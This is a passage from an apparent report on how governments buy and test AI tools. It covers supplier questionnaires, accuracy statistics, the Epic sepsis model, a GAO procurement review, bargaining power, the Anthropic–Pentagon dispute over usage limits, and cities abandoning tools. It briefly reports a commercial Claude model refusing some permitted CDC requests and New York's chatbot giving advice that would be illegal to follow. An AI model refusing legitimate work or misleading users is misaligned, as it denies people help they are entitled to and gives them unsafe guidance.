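The claimant has the strongest interest in enforcing the contract, but she is not a party to it, so she generally can't demand the benchmark results or have the tool suspended. If a fault in the tool saves the agency money by flagging too many people, the agency has little reason to complain on her behalf. Sanchez-Graells's objection to regulation by contract applies fully here, because the clause gives the buyer power over the supplier but leaves nobody to restrain the buyer. The federal False Claims Act offers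 a partial remedy. A company that knowingly makes false statements to get paid can owe triple damages, and a whistleblower may bring the case. An engineer who knew that her employer's attestation about a model was false could therefore act even if the agency did not, but an honest company that merely failed to test its model would not be liable under the Act.

An agency can make enforcement more likely by specifying in the order who runs the benchmark, how often, and the score below which that person must suspend the tool. For the 200 files, the order might require a monthly run, and suspension if fewer than 180 summaries mention the fact that cleared the claimant. The supplier would know the threshold before signing, and the official would not have to build a case for suspension from scratch while the tool was still running. Zava recommends testing each right during the pilot by calling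 the successor model, running a benchmark on the live system, and retrieving one record of its steps to see what is missing.

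## What buyers can find out before they sign

A contract can give an agency the right to run a benchmark every month, but only after the agency signs it. While the invented city is comparing bids for the fraud tool, it knows little beyond what the suppliers have told it. Many US governments try to learn more by sending every supplier the same questionnaire, the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet.

### What suppliers write on the form

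The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on subjects such as training data, performance and bias. Suppliers type their answers into blank boxes, and the Coalition keeps a public register of completed forms. Hundreds of suppliers and more than 300 public bodies have used it.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined what governments get back. They interviewed nine people who work for suppliers and ten who work in government, and collected 39 completed forms. Two of the researchers scored the forms separately, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled disagreements by discussion. On each topic, a form got one point for little or no relevant information, two for partial information and three for specifics.

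Suppliers did best at explaining what their product is for, where 16 of the 39 forms scored three points. On training data, 22 forms scored one point, ten scored two and only seven scored three. One supplier said that its system had learned from "tens of thousands of images" but not what the images showed.

The answers on performance were worse. Twenty-one forms contained no results, and 18 of these named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. No form scored three points. One of the more informative answers gave an office chatbot's precision as 79.5%, against a target of 90%, but did not explain how the supplier had measured it. No supplier reported a test on public data. Some reported time savings, such as 70 to 90% less time spent writing reports, rather than errors. A budget office would want to know about time savings, but they don't show whether the reports are correct.

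These forms come from suppliers that chose to deal with the Coalition, so the market as a whole may be less open than they suggest. The scores are also rough, because the rubric was not designed for this questionnaire.

### Why suppliers hold back

Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about competitors seeing what they disclosed, because the Coalition publishes many of the forms and anyone can use public-records laws to request what a company has written to a government. Small firms without lawyers were especially worried. Several regarded their prompts and methods of adapting a model as the main thing they had to sell.

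Other suppliers did not know the answers. A company that builds its product on a model like GPT-4 usually can't find out what data the developer used. Some suppliers suggested that the form should let them tick the name of the model instead.

Suppliers also use the form to advertise. The Coalition's register works as a marketplace, so a completed form may be the first thing a customer reads about a product. Some officials encourage this. One city finance specialist wanted no technical detail, only an explanation of how the product would solve the city's problem. A supplier that reports 79.5% accuracy also risks looking worse than a rival that writes "high accuracy".

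The first two reasons excuse some omissions but not the missing test results. A competitor can't copy a product by learning how often it is wrong, and a company that knows nothing about a model's training data can still test its own product. A city should therefore be much less willing to accept a blank answer about performance than one about training data.

Kuehnert and colleagues think the form works badly as an assessment but well as the start of a conversation. A privacy specialist in one city described a supplier that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them as a "gotcha". Another supplier wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review. A city could then ask who reviews the outputs and how often they overrule the system. The researchers advise governments to combine the form with audits, trials and advice from earlier customers, and advise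 the Coalition not to certify products on the form alone.

This seems sensible, but there is little evidence for it. The evidence comes mostly from interviews with people who were active in the Coalition, and the researchers did not measure whether follow-up questions led to better answers. City staff also have to know what to ask, and in the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, they often did not. Still, a city can easily learn from the blanks on a form what it will have to test itself.

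### What "90% accuracy" leaves out

One supplier in the study reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose three companies each offer the city a fraud tool and report 90% accuracy after testing it on 1,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent.

| | Frauds caught | Honest households flagged | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 900 |
| Tool B | 80 of 100 | 80 of 900 | 900 |
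| Tool C | 100 of 100 | 100 of 900 | 900 |

All three claims are true. Tool A never flags anyone, so it is useless. Half of the households that tools B and C flag are honest. Tool C catches 20 more frauds than tool B but puts 20 more honest households under suspicion, and the city has to decide whether that is worth it.

The results also depend on how common fraud is. If only 2% of the city's claims are fraudulent, tool B would catch 16 frauds in every 1,000 claims and flag about 87 honest households. Five in six of its flags would then be wrong, although the software is the same. The army that tested its drone on equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles had the same problem.

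Buyers also can't tell from the 90% figure how large the test was. If the tool got 45 of 50 answers right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. With 900 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%. An average can also hide poor accuracy for one group. If a tool is right 52% of the time for a group that makes up a twentieth of claimants, and 92% of the time for everyone else, it is still 90% accurate overall.

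The city should therefore ask for counts instead of a percentage: how many claims the supplier tested, how many were fraudulent, how many of those the tool caught, and how many honest households it flagged. A supplier that calculated the 90% honestly already has these numbers. It may not have them for each group of claimants, and it may never have tested the tool on claims like the city's, so the city also needs to run its own test.

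### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the city most fears that the tool's written explanation will accuse a claimant of something not in her file. Staff draw files at random, run them through the tool and check each explanation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n independent files is (1 − p)^n. With a 1% failure rate and 300 files, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

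If the tool failed at least 1% of the time, a run of 300 files without a failure would be unlikely, so after such a run the city can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. At that confidence level, the upper limit after n clean cases is about 3 divided by n. A hundred clean files rule out a rate above roughly 3%, and it takes 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. A tool that passes can still fail. If investigators read 2,000 explanations a year, a rate just under 1% would allow almost 20 false accusations.

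A single failure in 300 files raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the city would need to check about 475 files in total and find no further failures. Requiring a perfect score also rejects decent products. A tool that fails on average once in 200 files has about a 78% chance of failing at least once in a test of 300. The city should decide beforehand how many files it will check and how many failures it will accept. If the supplier repairs the tool after a failure, the city needs to test it on new files, because the supplier may have fixed only the cases it has seen.

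For more common errors, the city should estimate a range. If 12 of 200 file summaries leave out an important fact, the observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could be between about 3% and 10%. Two products that score 6% and 8% on a test of this size may be equally good.

The test cases must be independent. Ten questions about each of 30 files do not make 300 independent cases, because one badly scanned file could spoil all ten of its answers. The files must also resemble those the tool will process in use, so the city can't rely only on its 2,000 investigated claims, which are not a random sample.

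Testing how a system treats a small group takes a much larger random sample. Suppose 5% of claimants share a household with a disabled adult. A random sample of 300 files would include about 15 from this group, and finding no errors in those 15 would rule out only a failure rate above about 18% for the group. Including 300 of the group's files would take a random sample of about 6,000, which is 1,000 hours of checking at ten minutes a file.

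The city can avoid most of this work by drawing 300 files from the group and another 300 from everyone else, which takes 100 hours. To do this, it has to know who belongs to the group. A benefits office usually knows claimants' ages and household sizes, but it may not record their ethnicity or disabilities. Comparing groups takes more files. If the tool fails 8% of the time for one group and 4% of the time for everyone else, the city needs about 550 files from each for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

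### The sepsis model

Hospitals can test a model more easily than benefits offices can, because a hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had the condition the model predicted. A benefits office may never learn about fraud in claims it did not investigate. The best-known test of a purchased model comes from a hospital.

Epic Systems sells patient-record software and offers a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed and checked the first version on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

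In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,500 stays in their hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model sent alerts for 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. A model that never sent an alert would have had an accuracy of 93%, because only 7% of stays involved sepsis.

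The figures differed mainly because Epic and the researchers measured different things. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for recognising patients doctors were already treating. The researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Testing on 405,000 encounters, far more than any city could manage, did not solve this problem.

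Tests elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the first version that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In 2022 Epic released a second version that uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health organisations were still using the first.

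In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on about 227,000 patient visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alert level in each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Correct alerts |
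|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right this time. Most alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but four in five of its alerts were false because so few of its patients had sepsis. The alert levels differed so much between sites that Michigan would miss many more cases if it copied Emory's setting of 37.

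The model also could not give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before a usable score was available, and the researchers left them out of the figures above. A buyer who saw only the AUC would not know about these patients.

The new version was already in use during the test, so its alerts may have prompted some of the antibiotics and blood cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. A hospital would presumably buy the model to save lives, but the researchers did not test whether it does.

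### How many hospitals test

The Michigan test might have been a rarity. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes a Health Affairs study of 2,425 US hospitals in 2023, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had used their own data to test the models for accuracy and 44% had done so for bias, Healthcare Dive reported.

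Part of the other 39% probably tested some of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used the same survey and separated hospitals that tested most of their models from those that tested only some. In 2023, 63% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, and 80% had tested at least some. The Health Affairs figure seems to describe the 63% group.

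Testing has since become more thorough. In 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias, up from 44%. Another 15% did not know whether they had tested for accuracy. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half replied. A "test" might also mean anything from a study like Michigan's to a quick look at a few charts.

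Larger hospitals and those that belong to a chain were more likely to test. Nong worries about small and rural hospitals, which tend to buy ready-made models that may have been designed for very different patients. These hospitals therefore have the greatest need to test, but they also have the fewest staff to do it. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, lists other reasons Nong's team suggested for the lack of testing, including cost, no financial incentive and a belief that testing isn't required.

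Hospitals may find their newest tools, which use generative AI, harder to check than predictive ones. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most often to write notes from recordings of appointments. A hospital can check a sepsis prediction against whether the patient developed sepsis, but a clinician has to compare a note with the recording. Similarly, the city can compare the fraud tool's rankings with known outcomes, but somebody has to read its explanations.

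### Thirteen federal purchases

Federal agencies have more money and staff than most cities, but they struggle with many of the same things. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is a review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies: the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA), and the General Services Administration. GAO read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025 and interviewed the officials behind them. It also spoke to officials at the Department of Commerce. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they do not show how common each problem is, but officials at all five agencies described these six challenges:

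| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding technical experts | Staff buying a tool to help with veterans' claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a damage-assessment model's results with state partners |
| Slow purchasing | VA leaders said a standard contract can take two years to award |
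| Defining requirements | Early contracts for Maven, a military system that finds possible targets in images, were too vague to hold suppliers to account |
| Testing before and after the award | Officials at the federal standards institute said that well-defined universal tests do not exist yet |
| Price | One proposal for combat vehicles would have cost more than $500 million a year in licences |

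Some of these problems cause others. To meet a deadline, FEMA used an existing contract to buy a tool that drafts disaster plans, so it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. An agency without a data scientist may not notice that a contract lacks a testing requirement.

Officials did sometimes refuse. The Army turned down the licence proposal, which came to about $300,000 per vehicle per year. VA had a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, but retired it before it entered production because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost. A purchase decision should be able to stop a tool in this way. However, the staff did not write down what they had learned, even though VA was buying other AI tools for suicide prevention.

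FEMA similarly lost useful knowledge about its damage-assessment model. Staff found that the model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but didn't record either weakness, and FEMA then kept the supplier for another 12 months. Colleagues using the same contract after a different disaster might not have known about the weaknesses. FEMA has since retired the tool.

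None of the four agencies required staff to collect such lessons. GAO recommended that each agency collect them and send them to a shared repository run by the General Services Administration. All four agreed, but in July 2026 GAO still listed every recommendation as open. Written lessons would help an agency's few data scientists avoid repeating the same test, though they would not give the agency more data scientists.

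The Maven team also gave several suppliers small contracts and tested their products before making larger purchases. The invented city could similarly pay three bidders a modest fee to process the same 600 files, with the names removed. This would get around the paywalls that stopped other cities from trying a product before they signed. The city would need to budget for staff to check the results.

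### Borrowing other people's tests

Most small cities will not do all this alone. The cheapest help is another buyer's experience. If ten cities each checked 600 random files, together they would have the 6,000 needed to include about 300 from a group that makes up 5% of claimants. Pooling works only if the cities use the same version of the tool with similar settings. A tool that fails badly in one city may also look fine on average across ten, so each city should see its own figures as well as the total.

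A city that wants to share its tests should also get the right to do so in writing. FEMA could not share its model's results because it had not secured the rights when it awarded the contract. If the same test files circulate for years, suppliers will eventually see them and can tune their products to pass. To prevent this, cities can publish the results and the method but keep some of the files private.

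Certification could also spare cities some of the work. Agencies already look for certificates such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects data, but Kuehnert and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists for a model's behaviour, bias or fitness for a particular job. A general certificate for "fraud tools" would be hard to write, because the share of tool B's flags that were wrong could be half or five-sixths with the same software. A certifier could more easily confirm that the supplier's test took place, what cases it used and how many errors it found. That would fill many of the blanks on the FactSheet without approving the product for every use.

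Independent evaluators can find out more if they have access to real cases. The Michigan researchers did not work for Epic, and they had their own hospital's records. But their results appeared after hundreds of hospitals had installed the model, too late to inform those hospitals' decisions to buy it. A group of cities could pay a university to test a product before any of them buys it. The evaluator should work for the cities, because an evaluator paid by the supplier has a reason to judge the product leniently.

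The federal government also tests models centrally. The General Services Administration told GAO that it tests the performance of leading models for USAi, its chatbot platform for agencies, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with AI companies, plans security evaluations and methods that others can use. These tests should help the company that builds the fraud tool choose a model. The city can learn much less from them about the finished tool, which adds its own instructions, searches the city's documents and may fail to give the model a letter it would have interpreted correctly.

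*Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating AI in healthcare, argues that even a general-purpose model needs testing where people will use it. It attributes most prediction failures in healthcare to differences between the patients in a test and those in practice. The sepsis results support this, since four health systems using the same model needed four different alert levels.

Some results carry over better than others. A security hole in a product is a problem for every customer. Bad results tend to be more informative than good ones. If a neighbouring county found that the tool invents facts when a file contains handwritten letters, the city should expect the same until its own test shows otherwise. If the county found no errors, its files may have contained no handwriting. The city can still copy the county's definition of an error, its instructions for checkers and its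 list of known faults, and then spend its 100 hours on its own files.

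## Bargaining power, supplier limits on use, and the ability to leave

If a city's tests show that the fraud tool invents facts, the city still has to persuade the supplier to fix it. The supplier will probably agree if losing the customer would cost more than the repair. A buyer's power to set terms therefore depends mostly on what each side would do without the deal.

### What each side would lose

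Suppose the fraud tool would recover $500,000 a year in overpayments for the invented city and cost $200,000, a net gain of $300,000. The city's best alternative is to hire two more investigators, who would recover $430,000 and cost $180,000, a net gain of $250,000. The tool is therefore worth only $50,000 a year more than the alternative, and the city can walk away if the supplier's terms are likely to cost it more than that. If it couldn't hire anyone, walking away would lose it the full $300,000 a year, so it would accept much worse terms.

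The city pays the supplier $200,000 a year and costs $60,000 to serve, so the supplier would lose $140,000 a year if the city left. If the city asks for a weekly error report that costs $30,000 a year to produce, the supplier should agree, provided it believes the city would otherwise leave. Asking for accuracy figures for each group of claimants might be more expensive for the supplier, because other customers would then want the same figures and some might not like what they saw. If the supplier expects to lose $2 million that way, no city of this size can get the figures by threatening to leave. This may partly explain why suppliers in the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied so often refused to break down their accuracy by group.

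A buyer's bargaining power depends partly on the size of its contract relative to the supplier's sales. An order of $200,000 is 0.2% of sales for a company that sells $100 million a year, but 10% for a start-up that sells $2 million. A small city may therefore get better terms from a small company, but with a greater risk that the company goes bankrupt.

Rival suppliers help a buyer only if they differ on something the buyer wants. Three companies that all refuse to disclose their error rates will still compete on price, but a city that wants the error rates can't get them by switching from one company to another.

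A city with a good data analyst could also build a simple ranking itself. It already has the outcomes of 2,000 investigated claims a year, and it would know which facts the ranking used. For the written explanations, it could use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can't alter or withdraw a copy the city already has. However, the city would need someone to run and secure the model, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, though that probably matters little for summarising benefit claims. The city may never use either option, but it can bargain better if the supplier knows it could.

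Joint buying changes the supplier's incentives over the accuracy figures, because 15 cities of this size are worth $2.1 million a year to it, slightly more than the $2 million it fears losing. But the supplier has to believe that all 15 would leave, and a city whose staff love the product will be tempted to stay and rely on the others' threat to leave.

### A small city, a national government and an alliance

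San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and several hundred public agencies have joined. The Coalition publishes the FactSheet, template policies and contract terms, but it does not combine its members' purchases into a single order.

| Buyer | Source of power | Main weakness | What it has obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small city | It can refuse, or do without | A large supplier would hardly notice losing it | Help from some suppliers, but often only their standard terms |
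| US federal government | Very large orders, and rules that cover all its contracts | Staff come to depend on the products | Large discounts, and a standard clause on testing and suspension |
| GovAI Coalition | Many governments ask for the same information | Each member still decides alone what to buy | Completed questionnaires from hundreds of suppliers |

The Coalition got hundreds of companies to fill in its form, which a single city could hardly have done, but more than half of the forms in the sample that Kuehnert and colleagues scored contained no performance results. A supplier loses nothing by leaving the performance box blank if members buy from it anyway. The Coalition could get more disclosure if its members agreed not to buy any product without published error counts, although some cities would have to give up products they want.

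The federal government's OneGov programme has mostly won low prices, which are the easiest thing for a supplier to concede if it hopes to keep the customer for years.

Dutch universities obtained changes to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, through SURF, the IT cooperative that negotiates with software companies on their behalf. In December 2024 SURF published a privacy assessment of Copilot that found several high risks, and it advised members not to use the product. Microsoft made changes, and in September 2025 SURF stopped rating any of the risks as high, though it still urged caution. SURF had done one assessment for all its members, and its advice could cost Microsoft sales at many universities at once. It could also cite European privacy law as a standard, while a group of American cities asking about accuracy would lack one.

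### The two limits that Anthropic kept

A supplier can also make demands about how a buyer uses its product. AI companies commonly have usage policies, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In 2026, two lines in such a policy led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War.

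US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The federal trial court in San Francisco sets out the history, which was mostly undisputed, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

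Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. For two years the department did not treat the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company for up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", much like the "any lawful Government purpose" licence that GSA later put in its March draft. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all department contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

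Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

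Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

### From the directive to the courts

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

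Civilian agencies acted within hours. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials refused a pending request to authorise a Claude model. Each of these agencies had decided for itself to adopt or consider Claude, and there is no sign in the record that any of them reversed that decision because of how the model performed.

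The rulings conflict because Hegseth labeled Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each label in a different court.

| Date in 2026 | Trial court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin blocks the directives and the first label for the time being | |
| 8 April | | Judges refuse to pause the second label |
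| 27 August | Lin rules the measures unlawful | |
| 25 September | | Judges uphold the second label, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind the first label concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. One piece of evidence was an email to Amodei from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

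Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor and could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, and she did not order it to buy anything.

The appeals judges saw the matter differently from the start. MeriTalk reported that in April they weighed a fairly contained financial loss for one company against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war. At a May hearing covered in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that distrusts a model can simply not buy it, the sort of milder measure Congress requires officials to consider first. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

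In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which found the designation reasonable and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained" models shutting down in the middle of a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

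In early December 2026, the Department of Defense still excludes Claude from its contracts. The label that survived could in principle apply across the government, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained in July that for now it covers only that department's contracts and focuses on work under them rather than on a contractor's purely commercial use of Claude. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales elsewhere, and civilian agencies can still buy Claude through OneGov. The full appeals court has apparently not yet decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

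The dispute is a poor guide to what an ordinary buyer can do, because most of the pressure on Anthropic came from the government's power to stop other companies from dealing with it. The department's own agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic, while the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic kept its two limits despite this pressure.

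### Who should decide how a bought model is used

The government argues first that voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and courts can punish officials who break them, while nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a company that can forbid some lawful uses of its product can overrule decisions that belong to officials the public can remove, and the next company might forbid uses that the public strongly supports.

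There is also a practical argument about reliability, since soldiers need to know beforehand that a tool will work. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Nobody would want to rely on such a call during a missile attack. The department could also point to 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

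Anthropic argued mainly from its knowledge of the product. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A company that believes its product will fail at a job has an ordinary reason not to sell it for that job. It can also claim any seller's freedom to decline a sale, and here the buyer had other suppliers.

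The reliability argument seems weaker on these facts than in general. Lin found no evidence to rebut Anthropic's account that the models on the department's systems don't change by themselves, and that the company cannot view, alter or shut them down. The government then shifted its concern to future versions, which a hostile supplier could tamper with before delivery. That is a real danger, and the department's tests of each new version might miss it. But it applies to every model supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models, so the remaining question was whether the government could trust this particular supplier.

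The democratic argument is stronger, but "lawful" is a loose limit when the buyer writes many of its own rules. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, which it can revise, does not require an operator to approve each target. Congress could set a firmer limit by passing a law on either use. Such a law would come from elected representatives and bind every supplier, while Anthropic's policy binds only its own customers, as Hegseth pointed out to the company when he mentioned the other vendors.

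Even without such a law, a supplier's limit restrains the buyer, which few other safeguards do. Sanchez-Graells complained that under regulation by contract, nobody restrains the buyer. If the fraud tool's supplier forbade its customers to suspend payments automatically, a claimant would have some protection from her own city. But the supplier might never learn of a breach, and it could drop the rule to win a bigger customer.

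An open refusal during negotiations is also a fairly harmless way for a supplier to disagree, because the buyer can go elsewhere before anything depends on the product. If the government punishes companies for refusing, others may accept terms they think unsafe and keep their doubts to themselves. Anthropic raised a similar fear in its request for a rehearing. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the decision puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

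### What leaving costs

The agencies that dropped Claude within hours or days were mostly switching off a chatbot. The Department of Defense, which had built Claude into other systems, gave its offices 180 days to stop using it. The difference in time is a rough measure of lock-in, meaning how hard it is to leave a supplier.

Part of the cost of leaving is converting data. If the fraud tool stores investigators' notes in a format only it can read, the city has to pay someone to convert them. A new tool also needs fresh settings and tests, since a score of 70 in one product may mean something different in another. Staff have to learn the new tool and will work more slowly for a while. People can also stay with a product out of habit even when switching is technically easy, which was Tillipman's worry about the $1 chatbots.

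Suppose the supplier raises the price from $200,000 to $300,000 a year at renewal, and a rival offers an equally good tool at the old price. The city compares what each would cost over three years.

| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for three years | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| Moving and cleaning the data | – | $90,000 |
| Setting up and testing the new tool | – | $60,000 |
| Training and slower work | – | $45,000 |
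| Keeping the old tool for two months as well | – | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$900,000** | **$845,000** |

At the supplier's price of $300,000 a year, the city should leave because switching saves $55,000. But the supplier could have charged up to about $280,000 a year, 40% more than its rival, and staying would still have been cheaper. If the old tool's data format added another $100,000 to the cost of moving, the city would be better off staying even at the current price. Suppliers therefore have a good reason to make data hard to export, so the city should demand a usable export before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale.

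The comparison also depends on how many years it covers. Over a single year, staying costs $300,000 and switching costs $445,000. A finance office that looks only at next year's budget will renew each year because that is cheaper in the short term. After three years, it will have paid $55,000 more than if it had switched at the start.

The table also counts only the city's money. It leaves out the benefit to honest families if the rival's tool would accuse fewer of them. A council could reasonably decide to switch for that benefit even if the city lost money.

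Going back to no tool at all raises a different problem, lost skill. An investigator who has followed the ranking for five years may have forgotten how to spot a suspicious claim without it, and a new one may never have learned. If the city has also let two of its six investigators go, it needs to hire and train replacements before it can stop using the tool. The city might already choose 200 claims a year by other means to check whether the ranking works. If investigators pick half of these themselves, they keep some practice.

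Federal agencies must stop high-impact AI uses that don't comply with the rules, but an agency that has lost the people who did the work before will find that very hard. Agencies can protect against this most easily before launch, while the old procedure still exists and somebody can write it down.

### Three systems that cities gave up

Chicago began using ShotSpotter across much of the city under a 2018 contract. The system uses microphones and software to detect gunshots and alert the police. In 2021 the city's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts and found that the police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in only about 9% of them. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, because someone can fire a gun and leave no trace, but the result was weak for such an expensive system. Supporters, including many police officers and council members, believed the alerts helped officers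 reach victims sooner.

Brandon Johnson promised during his 2023 mayoral campaign to end Chicago's contract for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. He won, and in February 2024 he announced that the city would not renew the contract, which was by then worth $49 million and had only days left. He wanted to keep the sensors through the summer, when shootings peak and Chicago would host the Democratic convention, so the city had to negotiate an extension with a company it had just said it was leaving. The extension cost about $8.6 million. The council voted in September to keep the system, but Johnson rejected the vote, and Chicago stopped using the alerts that month.

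Bad timing can be expensive, as it was for Chicago. If the city had decided whether to renew a year before the contract expired, it could have negotiated terms for the last months while the company still hoped for a renewal.

New York City's chatbot for business owners cost far less and was easier to drop. The city launched it in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI services. In March 2024 The Markup, a news outlet, found that the bot gave advice that would be illegal to follow, such as that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online as a trial with stronger warnings. Nearly two years later a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, faced a large budget gap, called the bot "functionally unusable" and announced that the city would end it. He put its cost at around half a million dollars.

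No office relied on the bot, so there was almost no lock-in. The city kept it running anyway because nothing forced officials to act on the errors. An agreed minimum score for keeping the bot online would have given them a reason to shut it down in 2024, when business owners were still getting the bad advice.

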